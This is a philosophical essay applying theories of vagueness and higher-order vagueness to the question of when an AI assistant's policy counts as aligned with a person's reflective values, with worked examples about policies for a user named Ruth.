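A supervaluationist can reply that half of the principle still holds. If "P is aligned" is true, then P passes on every admissible idealization, so P is aligned. Only the step from "the claim is not true" to "the system is not aligned" fails, because it confuses the two negations. But this reply makes "true" a technical term, and supervaluationism was supposed to explain when a vague claim is true in the ordinary sense. A developer who publishes the verdict "not true" should therefore define "true", or avoid the word and write "Q is aligned on one of the three idealizations".

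### If vague sentences are never strictly true

Braun and Sider use much the same tools as supervaluationists but deny that super-truth is truth. They think a sentence can be true only if it has a unique meaning. A vague sentence has many equally good candidate meanings, so even "snow is white" isn't strictly true, and neither is "P is aligned". They call a sentence *approximately true* if it is true on all the legitimate ways of making it precise. People usually ignore vagueness and assert approximately true sentences, which is harmless because the differences between the candidate meanings rarely matter. In borderline cases, the vagueness is too obvious to ignore, and people hesitate to assert either the sentence or its negation.

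This view is consistent with the principle about truth. Any way of making "snow is white" precise also constrains what "true" can mean when applied to that sentence, so the two sides of the principle always match. Each instance of the principle is therefore approximately true, and people can assert it whenever they are ignoring vagueness.

An obvious objection is that *Vague, So Untrue* is full of vague words, so its own thesis isn't true. Braun and Sider accept this. They say their thesis is approximately true, that this last statement is itself only approximately true, and so on. They add that God could give words such as "refer" exact meanings and then state the theory truly. This seems consistent, though it is strange to say about one's own theory.

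Their view would change little in a published alignment claim. A developer could still write "P is aligned" in a summary for customers, who have no reason to think about the vagueness of "what Ruth would value on reflection". In the technical section, which discusses that vagueness, the developer should write "P is aligned on every admissible idealization" and not describe the claim as strictly true. The developer should assert neither that Q is aligned nor that it isn't.

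The developer should avoid the phrase "approximately true" because readers would take it to mean "nearly aligned". Braun and Sider warn against a similar misreading. If a jar contains 256,292 pennies, "there are 256,291 pennies in the jar" is very close to the truth, but it isn't approximately true in their sense. Likewise, if an assistant falls outside the tolerance by one point on every idealization, the claim that it is aligned isn't approximately true.

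### Keeping the machinery and dropping the gaps

*Supervaluationism without Gaps* keeps the rule that super-true claims are true and super-false claims are false, but it doesn't require a claim to be super-true to be true. It also applies the supervaluationist method to the word "true", so that on each idealization, "'Q is aligned' is true" holds exactly when "Q is aligned" holds. This equivalence holds on every idealization, so it is super-true. The statement that "Q is aligned" is either true or false is also super-true, although nothing determines which it is.

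Williamson anticipated this move and objected that "of supervaluationism, nothing remains articulate". If the claim about Q has a truth-value but nobody can say which, that sounds like ignorance, and the view seems no different from epistemicism.

The paper replies that "there is a fact of the matter" has two meanings. It can mean only that a claim is either true or false, and in that sense there is a fact about whether Q is aligned. It can also mean that the world and how people use language determine which it is. Epistemicists think they do, in a way we can't discover, while gapless supervaluationists think they don't.

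The paper gives the example of a game in which a player's favorite U.S. president is whoever she says he is. She announces only that he served in the twentieth century. All the presidents of that century were Democrats or Republicans, so her favorite was one or the other. But her announcement and the rules don't settle which, and there is no hidden answer.

This is a good answer to the charge of epistemicism, but it doesn't give much reason to reject truth-value gaps. It seems at least as natural to say that, until the player announces more, "her favorite president was a Democrat" is neither true nor false. The better reason to reject gaps is that doing so preserves the ordinary principle about truth.

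If the developer accepted the gapless view, it would write that it is *indeterminate* whether Q is aligned, instead of writing that the claim is "neither true nor false". The regulator's two release rules would become equivalent again, so the regulator would have to require that systems be "determinately aligned" to exclude Q. "Indeterminate" is probably the better word for most reports, because people who believe in gaps can accept it too.

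### Is indeterminacy a defect?

Some alignment researchers would see a verdict of "indeterminate" as a sign that something has gone wrong. Others have argued in online discussions that a good theory of alignment has to allow for that verdict.

Researchers who want a precise target say that "human values" refers to a real pattern in the world, much as "tree" does. They think the pattern can be precise even when some cases are unclear, just as a cluster of data points can have an exact average and spread when it is unclear whether some points at the edge belong to it. On this view, a system that aims at the pattern is perfectly aligned even if some questions about what a person wants have no clear answer, and there is a sharp difference between systems that aim at human values and systems that don't.

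Skeptics reply that a word doesn't necessarily refer to one thing. They ask whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag, or a log without its bark is a tree. The same person might answer differently after a different upbringing, and it isn't obvious that both answers approximate one concept. On this view, researchers should look for methods that work tolerably well without a precise notion of human values.

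Defenders of a precise target answer that "tree" helps people make predictions. Studying logs teaches people something about saplings, which would be hard to explain if the word covered unrelated things. People also revise their ideas of what they value as they learn, so an AI could aim at the values they are moving toward. The first point is a good reason to think that a person's values have some real structure. The second assumes that different ways of learning lead to the same values, and Ruth's two educations may not. Even if they did, the view behind the first point allows for unclear cases at the edges, so neither point shows that every alignment claim must be true or false.

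One reply to Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about ideal-advisor theories, was that a theory of heaps should be vague. A theory that required exactly 41 grains would be precise, but it would misdescribe what people mean by "heap". Similarly, if reflection leaves Ruth's values about lamb unsettled, a theory that gives a definite answer misdescribes her.

This is a good defense of vagueness in an account of what Ruth values, but a standard for products has a different purpose. Engineers state a load when they certify that a bridge is strong enough. A developer can likewise stipulate a precise standard and say that it has done so. The point about heaps also doesn't excuse vagueness that has nothing to do with Ruth, such as an unstated tolerance.

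### What to say and do about policy Q

A strict rule for assertion allows people to assert or certify only super-true claims, so the developer can't say that Q is aligned and a critic can't say that it isn't. Both can say that Q is within the tolerance under full information and outside it under the other two idealizations. An auditor should refuse to certify Q as aligned and make clear that the refusal isn't a finding that Q is misaligned.

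A lenient rule allows people to assert anything that isn't super-false. Like subvaluationism, it would let the developer advertise Q as aligned and also say that Q isn't aligned, so the strict rule is better for reports and certificates.

The lenient rule makes more sense for actions, because it can be permissible to do either of two things without being permissible to do both. Suppose policy P doesn't exist and the developer has to choose among Q, R and W. Q is still outside the tolerance under calm reflection, R is still outside it under full information, and W is outside it under every idealization. A strict rule for actions would forbid all three. Williams rejects accounts that give such advice, since "do none of these" doesn't help someone who has to do one of them. Under the lenient rule, the developer may choose Q or R but not W.

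The lenient rule also has a problem when P *is* available. Williams imagines you have promised to bring the bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. It isn't true that bringing the fork would break the promise, so the lenient rule permits it, yet you should obviously bring the spoon. Similarly, the lenient rule permits Q as well as P, although P is aligned on every idealization. One remedy is to prefer the option acceptable on the largest share of idealizations, which would favor P over R and R over Q. Williams thinks this kind of rule is the most promising for people who reject classical logic or the idea that every sentence is true or false. However, its results depend on how one counts idealizations.

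Before applying any of these rules, the developer should check whether the right action is really indeterminate. As Williams notes, an indeterminate fact doesn't always make the right action indeterminate. For example, the developer could require the assistant to ask Ruth before buying anything her idealizations disagree about. It would then be clear that the assistant should ask her about the lamb, even though it would still be indeterminate whether, on reflection, she would approve of buying it.

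Where no such policy exists, Williams thinks that people have to make up their minds. He holds a gapless kind of supervaluationism, on which exactly one way of making the language precise is correct but it is indeterminate which. On his account, an action is permissible if it isn't *determinately* wrong. This resembles the lenient rule, but Williams justifies it better. To condemn someone for choosing Q over R, a critic would have to claim that Q was the wrong choice, which is indeterminate. A critic who stays neutral on that question therefore has no grounds for condemnation. People who believe in gaps can't use this defense, because they accept that "choosing Q was permissible" isn't true, and a critic could hold that against them.

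For Williams, making up one's mind involves judging the indeterminate question and committing to act on that judgment in similar cases later, rather than just picking an option at random. Without the commitment, a series of choices can leave someone definitely worse off. Suppose Ruth has Q, and she loses the equivalent of 5 points each time she switches assistants. The developer moves her to R because the calm Ruth would prefer it, then back to Q because the fully informed Ruth would prefer that. She ends up with the assistant she started with and 10 points worse off on every idealization.

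Williams can also explain why the developer should choose P when it is available. Someone who settles an indeterminate question by judgment could easily have judged the other way, so the process is unreliable even if the choice turns out well. A conscientious person avoids relying on such judgments when she has a clearly acceptable option. If she has no such option, Williams expects her to feel uneasy about her choice, especially when the stakes are high.

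If P isn't available, someone still has to choose between Q and R. Preferably Ruth would choose, since the values are hers. If she chooses Q, the developer can say that she chose it knowing that her idealizations conflicted. The auditor, who doesn't have to choose an assistant for anyone, still has no basis for certifying that Q is aligned with what Ruth would value on reflection.

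## Combining alignment claims whose parts are indeterminate

It is indeterminate whether policy Q is aligned with what Ruth would value on reflection, and the same is true of policy R. Only Q is aligned under full information, and only R is aligned under calm reflection and under deliberation among copies. The claim that both are aligned is therefore false, because it is false under each of these idealizations.

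### Pink, red and small

In his 1975 paper, Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because drawing the line so that the blob counts as pink stops it from counting as red. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, because one could draw the lines for "pink" and "small" so that the blob counts as both, only one or neither.

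Fine uses the term *penumbral connection* for the possibility that logical relations hold between indeterminate sentences. Some of these connections link borderline cases of a single word. If Herbert counts as bald, for example, so does a man with fewer hairs. Others link different words, like "pink" and "red".

Theories that work out the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts, such as Strong Kleene, can't account for these connections. A three-valued truth table has a single entry for an "and" sentence with two indeterminate parts. If the entry is "indeterminate", the table gives the wrong result for "pink and red", and if it is "false", the table gives the wrong result for "pink and small". Fine's own version of the argument uses "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" instead of "pink and small". That sentence is equivalent to "the blob is pink", so it is indeterminate,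 but any such table gives it the same value as "pink and red".

Fine makes the same argument about "or". Every color in the relevant range is pink or red, so "the blob is pink or red" is true, while "the blob is pink or pink" is indeterminate. He also imagines several pretenders to a throne, each a borderline case of a rightful monarch. It is false that all of them are the rightful monarch, but indeterminate whether any particular one is.

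Adding more truth-values doesn't help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh proposed infinitely many, and some philosophers treat these as degrees of truth, since baldness comes in degrees. A common rule gives an "and" sentence the lower of its parts' degrees and an "or" sentence the higher. If "pink" and "red" are each true of the blob to degree 0.5, then "pink and red" is half true. A different rule could turn 0.5 and 0.5 into 0, but then "pink and pink" would also be completely false, because any rule that depends only on the two degrees has to treat these sentences alike.

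Fine points out that possibility works similarly. It could rain at noon tomorrow and it could stay dry, but it couldn't do both. It could, however, be both rainy and windy. Nobody expects to learn whether two things are possible together just from knowing that each is possible.

### The same argument about Q and R

The table applies this to Ruth's assistant, using the three original idealizations (full information, calm reflection and deliberation among copies) and a fourth, i4, the experience machine. In the last column, the degree of a simple claim is the share of the four idealizations on which it holds, and the degree of a compound claim is set by the lower-or-higher rule.

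| Claim | i1 | i2 | i3 | Verdict on i1–i3 | i4 | Verdict with i4 | Degree with i4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is aligned | yes | yes | yes | true | no | neither | 0.75 |
| Q is aligned | yes | no | no | neither | yes | neither | 0.5 |
| R is aligned | no | yes | yes | neither | no | neither | 0.5 |
| Q and R are both aligned | no | no | no | false | no | false | 0.5 |
| Q or R is aligned | yes | yes | yes | true | yes | true | 0.5 |
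| P and Q are both aligned | yes | no | no | neither | no | neither | 0.5 |

On the first three idealizations, P is aligned, so "P and Q are both aligned" has the same status as "Q is aligned". Adding i4, on which P is not aligned, makes "P is aligned" indeterminate too, which brings the case closer to Fine's. Both "P and Q" and "Q and R" now have indeterminate parts, but the first is indeterminate and the second is false. The verdicts on "Q and R" and "Q or R" don't change, because on i4 Q is aligned and R is not.

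The degree theory gives all three compound claims a value of 0.5. A developer could calculate the degrees differently, such as from the size of the shortfalls, but under the lower-of-the-two rule "Q and R are both aligned" still can't be completely false unless one of its parts is. The problem is the rule for combining degrees, not the use of numbers. The share of idealizations on which *both* Q and R are aligned is 0, and the share on which at least one is aligned is 1. So a judge who weights idealizations should apply the weights to the whole claim.

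Some philosophers would keep the truth tables anyway. Oms (2010) describes two conflicting intuitions. The first is that some sentences about borderline cases seem true almost by definition. The second is that the status of a compound sentence depends on the status of its parts, in which case these sentences shouldn't have a truth-value. Jamie Tappenden gives priority to the second intuition. That may be reasonable for colors, but it is harder to defend for Q and R. If an auditor reported that it was indeterminate whether both were aligned, readers would reasonably infer that some admissible idealization accepted both, but none does.

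Wen-fang Wang proposes a theory with three truth-values on which a vague language has several correct interpretations, and argues that it can handle penumbral connection with suitable conditionals. This might make "if Q is aligned, R isn't" true. But if "and" still follows a three-valued table, "Q is aligned and Q is aligned" will have the same value as "Q is aligned and R is aligned" on any interpretation that makes both "Q is aligned" and "R is aligned" indeterminate.

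Unlike pink and red, which exclude each other because of what the words mean, Q and R exclude each other only because of their scores. If the tolerance were 12 points instead of 10, both would be aligned under deliberation among copies, and "Q and R are both aligned" would be neither true nor false.

Admitting mixtures of the idealizations would turn both verdicts into gaps. On a mixture of 15% full information and 85% deliberation among copies, Q and R each fall about 9.5 points short of P, so both are aligned. On a mixture of 43% full information and 57% calm reflection, they each fall about 10.4 points short, so neither is. A system that passes on several idealizations also passes on all their mixtures, but the same isn't true of "Q or R", because which policy passes depends on the idealization.

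### Reading every value word on the same idealization

An idealization of Ruth settles what "aligned" means, what she would want, and what she would count as harm. When she changes her mind about lambs, all three may change together, just as moving the line for "pink" also moves the line for "red".

Arguments about alignment therefore need a coordination rule that requires "aligned", "harm" and "what people want" to be read on the same idealization throughout. This rule follows from supervaluationism when idealizations replace precisifications. Breaking it is the same kind of mistake as accepting this argument from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness: no child should work, every person is a child of someone, and therefore no one should work.

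The switch is easier to miss when both readings concern the same person's values. Consider this argument for policy Q, which buys lamb every week:

1. Q does what Ruth would want.
2. An assistant that does what Ruth would want is aligned with her values.
3. An assistant that is aligned with her values does no serious harm.
4. Therefore, Q does no serious harm.

Suppose the fully informed Ruth sees no harm in the painless death of a lamb that has lived well, but the calm Ruth considers it a serious harm. Suppose any serious harm puts an assistant more than 10 points behind the best policy, so that step 3 is true on every idealization. The developer supports step 1 with evidence about the fully informed Ruth, who wants the lamb. A reader who shares the calm Ruth's view of animals then takes step 4 to mean that no animal has died.

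Under full information, the argument is sound, but its conclusion doesn't cover harm to the lambs. Under calm reflection, the conclusion would cover that harm, but step 1 is false. The reader is reassured only because she reads step 1 under full information and step 4 under calm reflection. Naming the idealization each time would prevent this. For example, "Q does nothing that the fully informed Ruth would count as serious harm" is true, and readers can still ask about the other two idealizations.

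The switch can also happen between documents. One report might call Q aligned, citing the full-information idealization, while another calls R aligned, citing the calm-reflection idealization. A family that buys both may think it has two aligned assistants. Each report has some evidence behind it, but the family's belief is false on every idealization.

Some words don't need coordinating because they don't depend on Ruth's values. "Harm" is one of them if it means physical injury to a person, and the developer should say so if that is the meaning. A claim that involves two people's values needs more checking. Suppose the claim is that an assistant is aligned with Ruth's values and harmless by Tom's. If Ruth has three admissible idealizations and Tom has two, there are six pairs to check, unless there is some reason to match particular idealizations of hers with particular ones of his.

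Varzi describes two tests of an argument's validity that fit supervaluationism. An argument passes the *global* test if its conclusion is super-true whenever all its premises are. It passes the *local* test, which he prefers, if its conclusion is true on every precisification on which all its premises are true. The coordination rule is a way of applying the local test. For arguments with one conclusion, the two tests give the same results unless the argument contains the word "determinately".

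The local test has the advantage of letting one reason from assumptions that aren't super-true. Varzi's example is someone who isn't sure exactly what "small" means but is sure that, if one thing is small, anything shorter is small too. Similarly, a judge can work out what would follow if Q were aligned without first deciding whether it is.

### What a judge may infer

In the table, T is any policy that scores at least as high as P on every idealization. The examples use i1 to i3 and a tolerance of 10 unless otherwise stated.

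| What is true | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is honest enough, and it leaves people enough control | It does both | Yes | Both parts hold on every idealization |
| All the premises of an argument | Anything that follows by ordinary logic | Yes | The argument works on each idealization |
| P is aligned | T is aligned | Yes | T's shortfall is never outside the tolerance |
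| Q or R is aligned | Either "Q is aligned" or "R is aligned" is true | No | Q fails on i2 and i3, and R fails on i1 |
| Q and R aren't both aligned | At least one of the two claims is false | No | Each policy passes somewhere |
| Some policy is best | One policy is best on every idealization | No | The best policies are Q, R and P in turn |
| On every idealization, some policy is aligned | Some policy is aligned on every idealization | No | With a tolerance of 5, none of the four is |

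An "and" claim is true if all its parts are true, but a judge can be confident of each part and much less confident of the whole. A judge who is 95% sure of each of ten assurances should be only about 60% sure of all ten if they are independent, and might have reason to be only 50% sure if they aren't. So a developer can't use the rule in the first row to combine ten fairly well-supported claims into one well-supported claim.

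The inference from P to T works even if T is a new release. On any idealization where T is the best policy available, its shortfall is zero. On the others, the best score stays the same, so T falls short by no more than P did. But P may lose its own status when T is released, just as it could when a competitor is released. "At least as good" here means at least as good overall, by the values of each idealization. An upgrade that does better on one safety test but worse on something else Ruth cares about might not qualify.

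A developer can't release "Q or R". Tossing a coin between them doesn't help, because the expected score falls 20 points short under full information and 15 under calm reflection. But the "or" claim implies that no admissible version of Ruth would reject both policies, which might be a reason to keep both on the market.

Claims that an aligned policy exists need even more care. On any idealization, the best available policy has a shortfall of zero, so it is always true that some available policy is aligned, however bad the options are. A developer that announces "an aligned assistant is available" may therefore have told its customers nothing. It should instead name an assistant that is aligned on every idealization, so that customers can check the claim.

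### True claims without a true part

Many people find it hard to accept that "Q or R is aligned" can be true when neither "Q is aligned" nor "R is aligned" is. Varzi, following Tappenden, calls this the "objection from upper-case letters" because the critic insists that EITHER one OR the other must be true. Varzi thinks supervaluationists have to accept this feature of their theory.

Fine states the objection more carefully. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, supervaluationists still say it is true that he is bald or not bald. But a true "or" sentence seems to need at least one true part, which would make "Herbert is bald" either true or false, so he wouldn't be a borderline case. Fine thinks it would be perverse to deny that this argument has force.

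Fine replies that the argument uses "true" in two senses. If it means true on a single precisification, a true "or" sentence always has a true part, but there are no truth-value gaps. If it means super-true, there are gaps, but the part that makes the sentence true can differ between precisifications. Fine compares this to "John went to the bank or he didn't", when John has gone fishing and nobody has said which kind of bank they mean. If "bank" means a river bank, the sentence is true because he went to one, and if it means a money bank, the sentence is true because he didn't. Likewise, "Q or R is aligned" is true because of Q under full information and because of R on the other two idealizations.

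This shows that supervaluationists aren't contradicting themselves, though Fine admits that the result is counterintuitive. Here, everyone can agree about which policy passes on which idealization and disagree only about whether to call the combined claim "true". The greater risk is that customers will take "Q or R is aligned" to mean "we have established that Q is, or that R is". It would be clearer to write "each idealization accepts one of these policies, but they don't all accept the same one".

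### An exact point in training

The complaint is more serious when a system improves gradually. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 versions of an assistant during training. The assistant becomes aligned at version 400 under full information, at version 520 under deliberation among copies and at version 650 under calm reflection, and it stays aligned after that. On every idealization, some version isn't aligned and the next one is. "There is an exact point in training at which the assistant became aligned" is therefore super-true, although no version is the first aligned one on all three idealizations.

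Supervaluationists can say here, as they do about the heap, that the boundary isn't genuinely sharp. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the drawback is that "there is" claims can be true without having any true instance. Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, accepts this drawback because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

Fine suggests two reasons why the claim sounds wrong. One is again that the point shifts between precisifications. The other is that any particular point seems arbitrary, which need not be due to vagueness. For example, it sounds just as odd that one more straw should break a camel's back, even though some straw does.

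Fine has since given up supervaluationism. In *The Possibility of Vagueness* (2017), he imagines a row of men ranging from completely bald to very hairy, and says we should deny, for each neighboring pair, that baldness stops there. Supervaluationists neither assert nor deny that it stops at any given pair, which Fine now calls "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive". To deny every cut-off without contradiction, he has to deny that *all* the men are either bald or not bald, while never denying it of any single man.

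This is closer to what most people would want to say about the row of men, but it suits alignment claims less well. On Fine's new account, a single case can't be indeterminate by itself, only a whole range of cases can, so an auditor couldn't use the account to explain why it is indeterminate whether Q is aligned.

His complaint also has less force against the claim about training than against the same claim about baldness. Nobody has decided how many hairs a bald man may have, so an exact number seems arbitrary. But the developer announced a tolerance of 10 points. If the shortfall under full information is 10.1 at version 399 and 9.9 at version 400, that tolerance explains why the line falls between them. The three idealizations put the line in different places because they result in different values.

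From version 650 on, the assistant is aligned on all three idealizations, so a developer who wants to say when it became aligned can safely say "by version 650, on every idealization we admitted". That number is exact only because the list of idealizations is exact. If it is unclear whether calm reflection belongs on the list, it is also unclear whether the developer should name version 650 or version 520.

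## When admissibility is itself vague

Policy P, which has Ruth's assistant buy lamb a few times a year, passes under the three undisputed idealizations but fails under i4, the values Ruth would have after years in an experience machine. So whether "P is aligned" is true depends on whether i4 is admissible, which may also have no sharp answer.

Imagine a series of sixteen idealizations, j0 to j15. In j0, several copies of Ruth deliberate until they settle on an answer, as in i3. At each later step the copies spend a little more time in the machine and a little less deliberating, and j15 is the same as i4. Suppose P's shortfall at step k is k points. With a tolerance of 10, P passes at steps 0 to 10 and fails from step 11 on.

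Suppose steps 0 to 6 are plainly admissible, because a few afternoons in the machine wouldn't stop anyone from reflecting. People dispute the later steps, and nobody can say which afternoon makes the difference. We can assume that if a step is admissible, so are all the steps before it. If the last admissible step is from 6 to 10, P passes on every admissible idealization, so the claim that it is aligned is super-true. If the last admissible step is from 11 to 15, the claim falls into a truth-value gap. If nothing settles which range the last admissible step is in, it is indeterminate whether P is *determinately* aligned. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

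A developer and a critic could agree on every score in the series but disagree about whether the claim is true, because they disagree about the machine. Some verdicts don't depend on the machine. Wherever the line falls, P is not determinately misaligned, and policy W, which does nothing, is 100 points short at every step.

### The logic of "determinately"

"Admissible" is partly a value word, since deciding which idealizations are legitimate takes value judgments. A Ruth whose values have changed may therefore draw the line in a different place. Suppose each idealized Ruth would draw it six steps beyond herself, or at j15 if fewer than six steps remain. From j0 the last admissible step is 6, from j4 it is 10, and from j9 onward it is 15. (Letting these Ruths *choose* the standard would be circular. Their opinions serve here only to represent different places where the line could go.)

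Write DA for "determinately A", and s R t for "t counts as admissible from s". Then

DA is true at s if and only if A is true at every t such that s R t.

*Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness* (Cobreros 2011) gives this definition for ordinary vague words. The definition copies the standard treatment of necessity, on which a claim is necessary if it holds in every world that is possible from this one.

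If the line is sharp, every idealization inside it counts as admissible from every other. The operator then obeys three laws:

- If DA, then A.
- If DA, then DDA.
- If not DA, then D(not DA).

Logicians call the resulting system S5. In S5, "determinately determinately aligned" means no more than "determinately aligned", so there is no higher-order vagueness.

In the series, the line moves. The table shows what holds at each step.

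| Claim | j0 to j4 | j5 to j10 | j11 to j15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is aligned | true | true | false |
| P is determinately aligned | true | false | false |
| P is determinately determinately aligned | false | false | false |

The second law fails at j0. P passes at steps 0 to 6, so it is determinately aligned at j0, but it isn't determinately aligned at j5 or j6, which both count as admissible from j0. The third law fails at j5. P isn't determinately aligned there, but it is at j0, which counts as admissible from j5.

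The second law would hold if R were transitive, meaning that whenever t is admissible from s, and u from t, u is also admissible from s. In the series, j6 is admissible from j0, and j12 from j6, but j12 isn't admissible from j0. If R were transitive, j12 would be admissible from j0, and then so would j15. Every step would be admissible from every other, and the line would be sharp again, at the far end of the series. Rejecting transitivity therefore amounts to denying that a string of small steps can take us from a few afternoons in the machine to a life spent in it.

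Only the first law survives, along with the rule that whatever follows logically from determinate claims is determinate. This weaker system is called T. Fine reached it in 1975 by a more elaborate route, choosing a precisification, then a set of admissible precisifications, then a set of admissible sets, and so on. He notes that even the first law rests on an assumption, which here is that every idealization is admissible by its own standards. That assumption would fail if Ruth came to regard her own way of reflecting as illegitimate.

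### Rules of inference that fail

The word "determinately" creates a logical problem even when the list of admissible idealizations is sharp. On the global test of validity, which requires only that super-true premises lead to a super-true conclusion, "A, therefore DA" (determinately A) is valid, since if A holds on every admissible idealization, so does DA. But as Fine observed, the conditional "if A, then DA" isn't valid. When A is indeterminate, the conditional is false on the idealizations where A holds, because DA holds on none.

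Four familiar rules of reasoning then fail. The table applies them to policy Q, which is aligned under full information (i1) but not under calm reflection (i2) or deliberation among copies (i3).

| Rule | What it would let us conclude about Q | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional proof: if B follows from A, then "if A, then B" is valid | If Q is aligned, it is determinately aligned | False under full information |
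| Contraposition: if B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B" | Q isn't determinately aligned, so it isn't aligned | The premise is true and the conclusion isn't |
| Reductio: if A leads to a contradiction, "not A" is valid | Q can't be aligned without being determinately aligned | False under full information |
| Argument by cases: if C follows from A and also from B, it follows from "A or B" | Q is either determinately aligned or determinately not aligned | False on all three idealizations |

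Someone might argue that Q is either aligned or not, that if it is aligned then it passes everywhere, and that if it isn't then it fails everywhere. This argument would rule out truth-value gaps. The mistake is to treat supposing that Q is aligned as supposing that someone has established it.

Timothy Williamson, an epistemicist, uses these failures against supervaluationists, who say that their theory preserves classical logic. The rules matter in practice because people often reason by supposing things. Rosanna Keefe replies that the rules fail only in arguments containing "determinately" or similar expressions, and that they can be repaired by adding "determinately" to the supposition. Under the repaired version of conditional proof, if B follows from A, then "if *determinately* A, then B" is valid. For Q, this yields only that if Q is determinately aligned, it is determinately aligned.

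Varzi thinks the repaired rules are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because, as Brian Weatherson pointed out, they can't prove even "if p, then p" by themselves. Supervaluationists would have to keep the old rules too and restrict each set to its own kind of argument. The repaired rules are too strong because, by the global test, DA follows from A, and DDA from DA, so DDA follows from A. Repaired conditional proof then makes "if DA, then DDA" valid, a law that fails at j0. Keefe's repair would therefore rule out higher-order vagueness, at least of the kind this operator can express.

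Another way to save the rules is to let "determinately" mean "already true before anyone makes the language more precise". Varzi answers that we could still introduce a second operator with the original meaning, and the problem would return.

His own solution is the local test, which requires an argument to work on each idealization separately. "A, therefore DA" fails that test, since under full information Q is aligned but not determinately aligned. All four rules are then safe. Anyone who still wants the global test can define it by adding "it is super-true that" to the premises and the conclusion. Cobreros objects that a valid argument should preserve truth, and that the local test preserves only truth on a single precisification, where there are no truth-value gaps. A supervaluationist who identifies truth with super-truth can't accept that.

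### Graff Fara's argument

Delia Graff Fara's *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) raises a more serious problem for the global test. Cobreros presents her argument using a row of men of decreasing height, but it works equally well for idealizations.

Take four of them, m1 to m4. In m1 Ruth never enters the machine, and in m4 she never leaves it. Suppose m1 is clearly admissible and m4 clearly isn't. A believer in truth-value gaps explains why there seems to be no sharp change in between by saying that no determinately admissible idealization comes immediately before a determinately inadmissible one. This is a *gap principle*. But there also seems to be no sharp change from "determinately admissible" to "not determinately admissible", so the same explanation requires a gap principle for "determinately admissible", another for "determinately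 determinately admissible", and so on. (A realistic series would have many more members, so that neighbors really were hard to tell apart. Four keep the proof short.)

Now combine these principles with the rule that lets us go from A to DA:

1. m4 is not admissible, so it is determinately not admissible.
2. By the first gap principle, m3 is not determinately admissible. By the rule, this is itself determinate.
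3. By the second gap principle, m2 is not determinately determinately admissible. Again by the rule, this is determinate.
4. By the third gap principle, m1 is not determinately determinately determinately admissible.
5. But m1 is admissible, so three uses of the rule show that it *is* determinately determinately determinately admissible.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. A series of sixteen would need fifteen gap principles but lead to the same contradiction. Crispin Wright had published a similar proof earlier, but critics objected that it applied the rule to mere suppositions. Graff Fara's version applies the rule only to claims already established as true, so the failures of conditional proof and the other rules do not undermine it.

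### Ways out

Deriving the contradiction requires the rule from A to DA, so one response is to adopt a test of validity that doesn't license that rule, such as the local test. Cobreros proposes a compromise called *regional* validity. A claim is regionally true at a point if it holds at every point that counts as admissible from there, and an argument is regionally valid if it preserves regional truth. Regional truth allows for gaps, unlike truth on a single idealization. Because a claim can be regionally true at one point and not at another, it also allows for higher-order vagueness, which super-truth on a fixed list does not.

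The series j0 to j15 shows how this blocks the rule. "P is aligned" is regionally true at j0, because P passes at steps 0 to 6, but "P is determinately aligned" isn't, because it is false at j5 and j6. Cobreros argues that supervaluationists can then accept all the gap principles. Reductio still fails, however, because "Q is aligned but not determinately aligned" can hold at a single point even though it is never regionally true.

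Accepting all the gap principles also has a drawback, whichever test one uses. Suppose they hold at every point and m1 is admissible "to the third order", with three "determinately"s in front. The third principle then implies that some point admissible from here makes m2 admissible to the second order. The second implies that some point admissible from that one makes m3 determinately admissible, and the first implies that some point admissible from that one in turn makes m4 admissible. So m4 can't be inadmissible to the third order, and one of the two clear cases, never entering the machine or never leaving it, is not quite as clear as it looks. In a series of sixteen this happens only at the fifteenth order, where hardly anyone has an opinion, so the drawback seems bearable.

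Another response is to deny that there are any higher orders at all, as Wright (2010) does in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*. He thinks philosophers treat them as a basic fact about vague language only because they misunderstand ordinary vagueness. Varzi, who believes in higher-order vagueness, knows of only one argument that vagueness must involve it. In it, Dominic Hyde argues that some words are vague and that "vague" is one of them. But Hyde supports the second claim with a proof by Roy Sorensen that assumes some words are higher-order vague, so the argument is circular.

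Fine's 1975 construction can represent vagueness that stops at any chosen order, but he found no order at which it seemed natural to stop. Anyone who does stop has to give up the next gap principle and accept a sharp line there. Such a line is hard to believe in for "bald", but easier to accept for "admissible" when a developer has defined the word for its own reports, since people can make a technical term as precise as they like. But "reflection" is an ordinary word, so a developer's definition doesn't settle whether a month in the machine counts as reflection.

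Keefe keeps the global test and says instead that the language in which we state the theory is vague. When a judge writes "P passes on every admissible idealization", the word "admissible" is vague. None of the languages we might use can express its own vagueness, so the judge needs a second language to describe the vagueness of the first, a third to describe the vagueness of the second, and so on without end. Each language has its own "determinately".

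Williamson had shown why something like this is necessary. "Determinately* A" means that A, and determinately A, and determinately determinately A, and so on forever. Repeating this operator adds nothing, so it seems to bring back a sharp line. In the series, j15 is three moves from j0 (by way of j6 and j12), so at j0 "determinately* aligned" means passing at all sixteen steps. Williamson allows that the new operator might still be vague in a way that it can't itself express, since the fact that repeating it adds nothing doesn't make it precise.

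*Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness*, an essay on Keefe's theory, argues that her hierarchy still runs out of cases. The first order has three categories: determinately admissible, borderline and determinately inadmissible. Each higher order adds a borderline category between every neighboring pair, which gives five categories, then nine, then seventeen. A series of only sixteen idealizations can't fill seventeen categories, and an empty borderline category leaves a sharp boundary.

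Varzi, who once sympathized with Keefe's approach, now has two other doubts about it. The first is that people use "true" and "definitely" without any level in mind, as when someone says that everything John believes is true. The second, a worry he repeats from Fine, is that the approach explains things backwards. "True" has borderline cases because words like "small" do. This second doubt has less force for alignment. The claim that P is aligned is unclear because it is unclear which idealizations are admissible, so the vagueness starts in the judge's own vocabulary.

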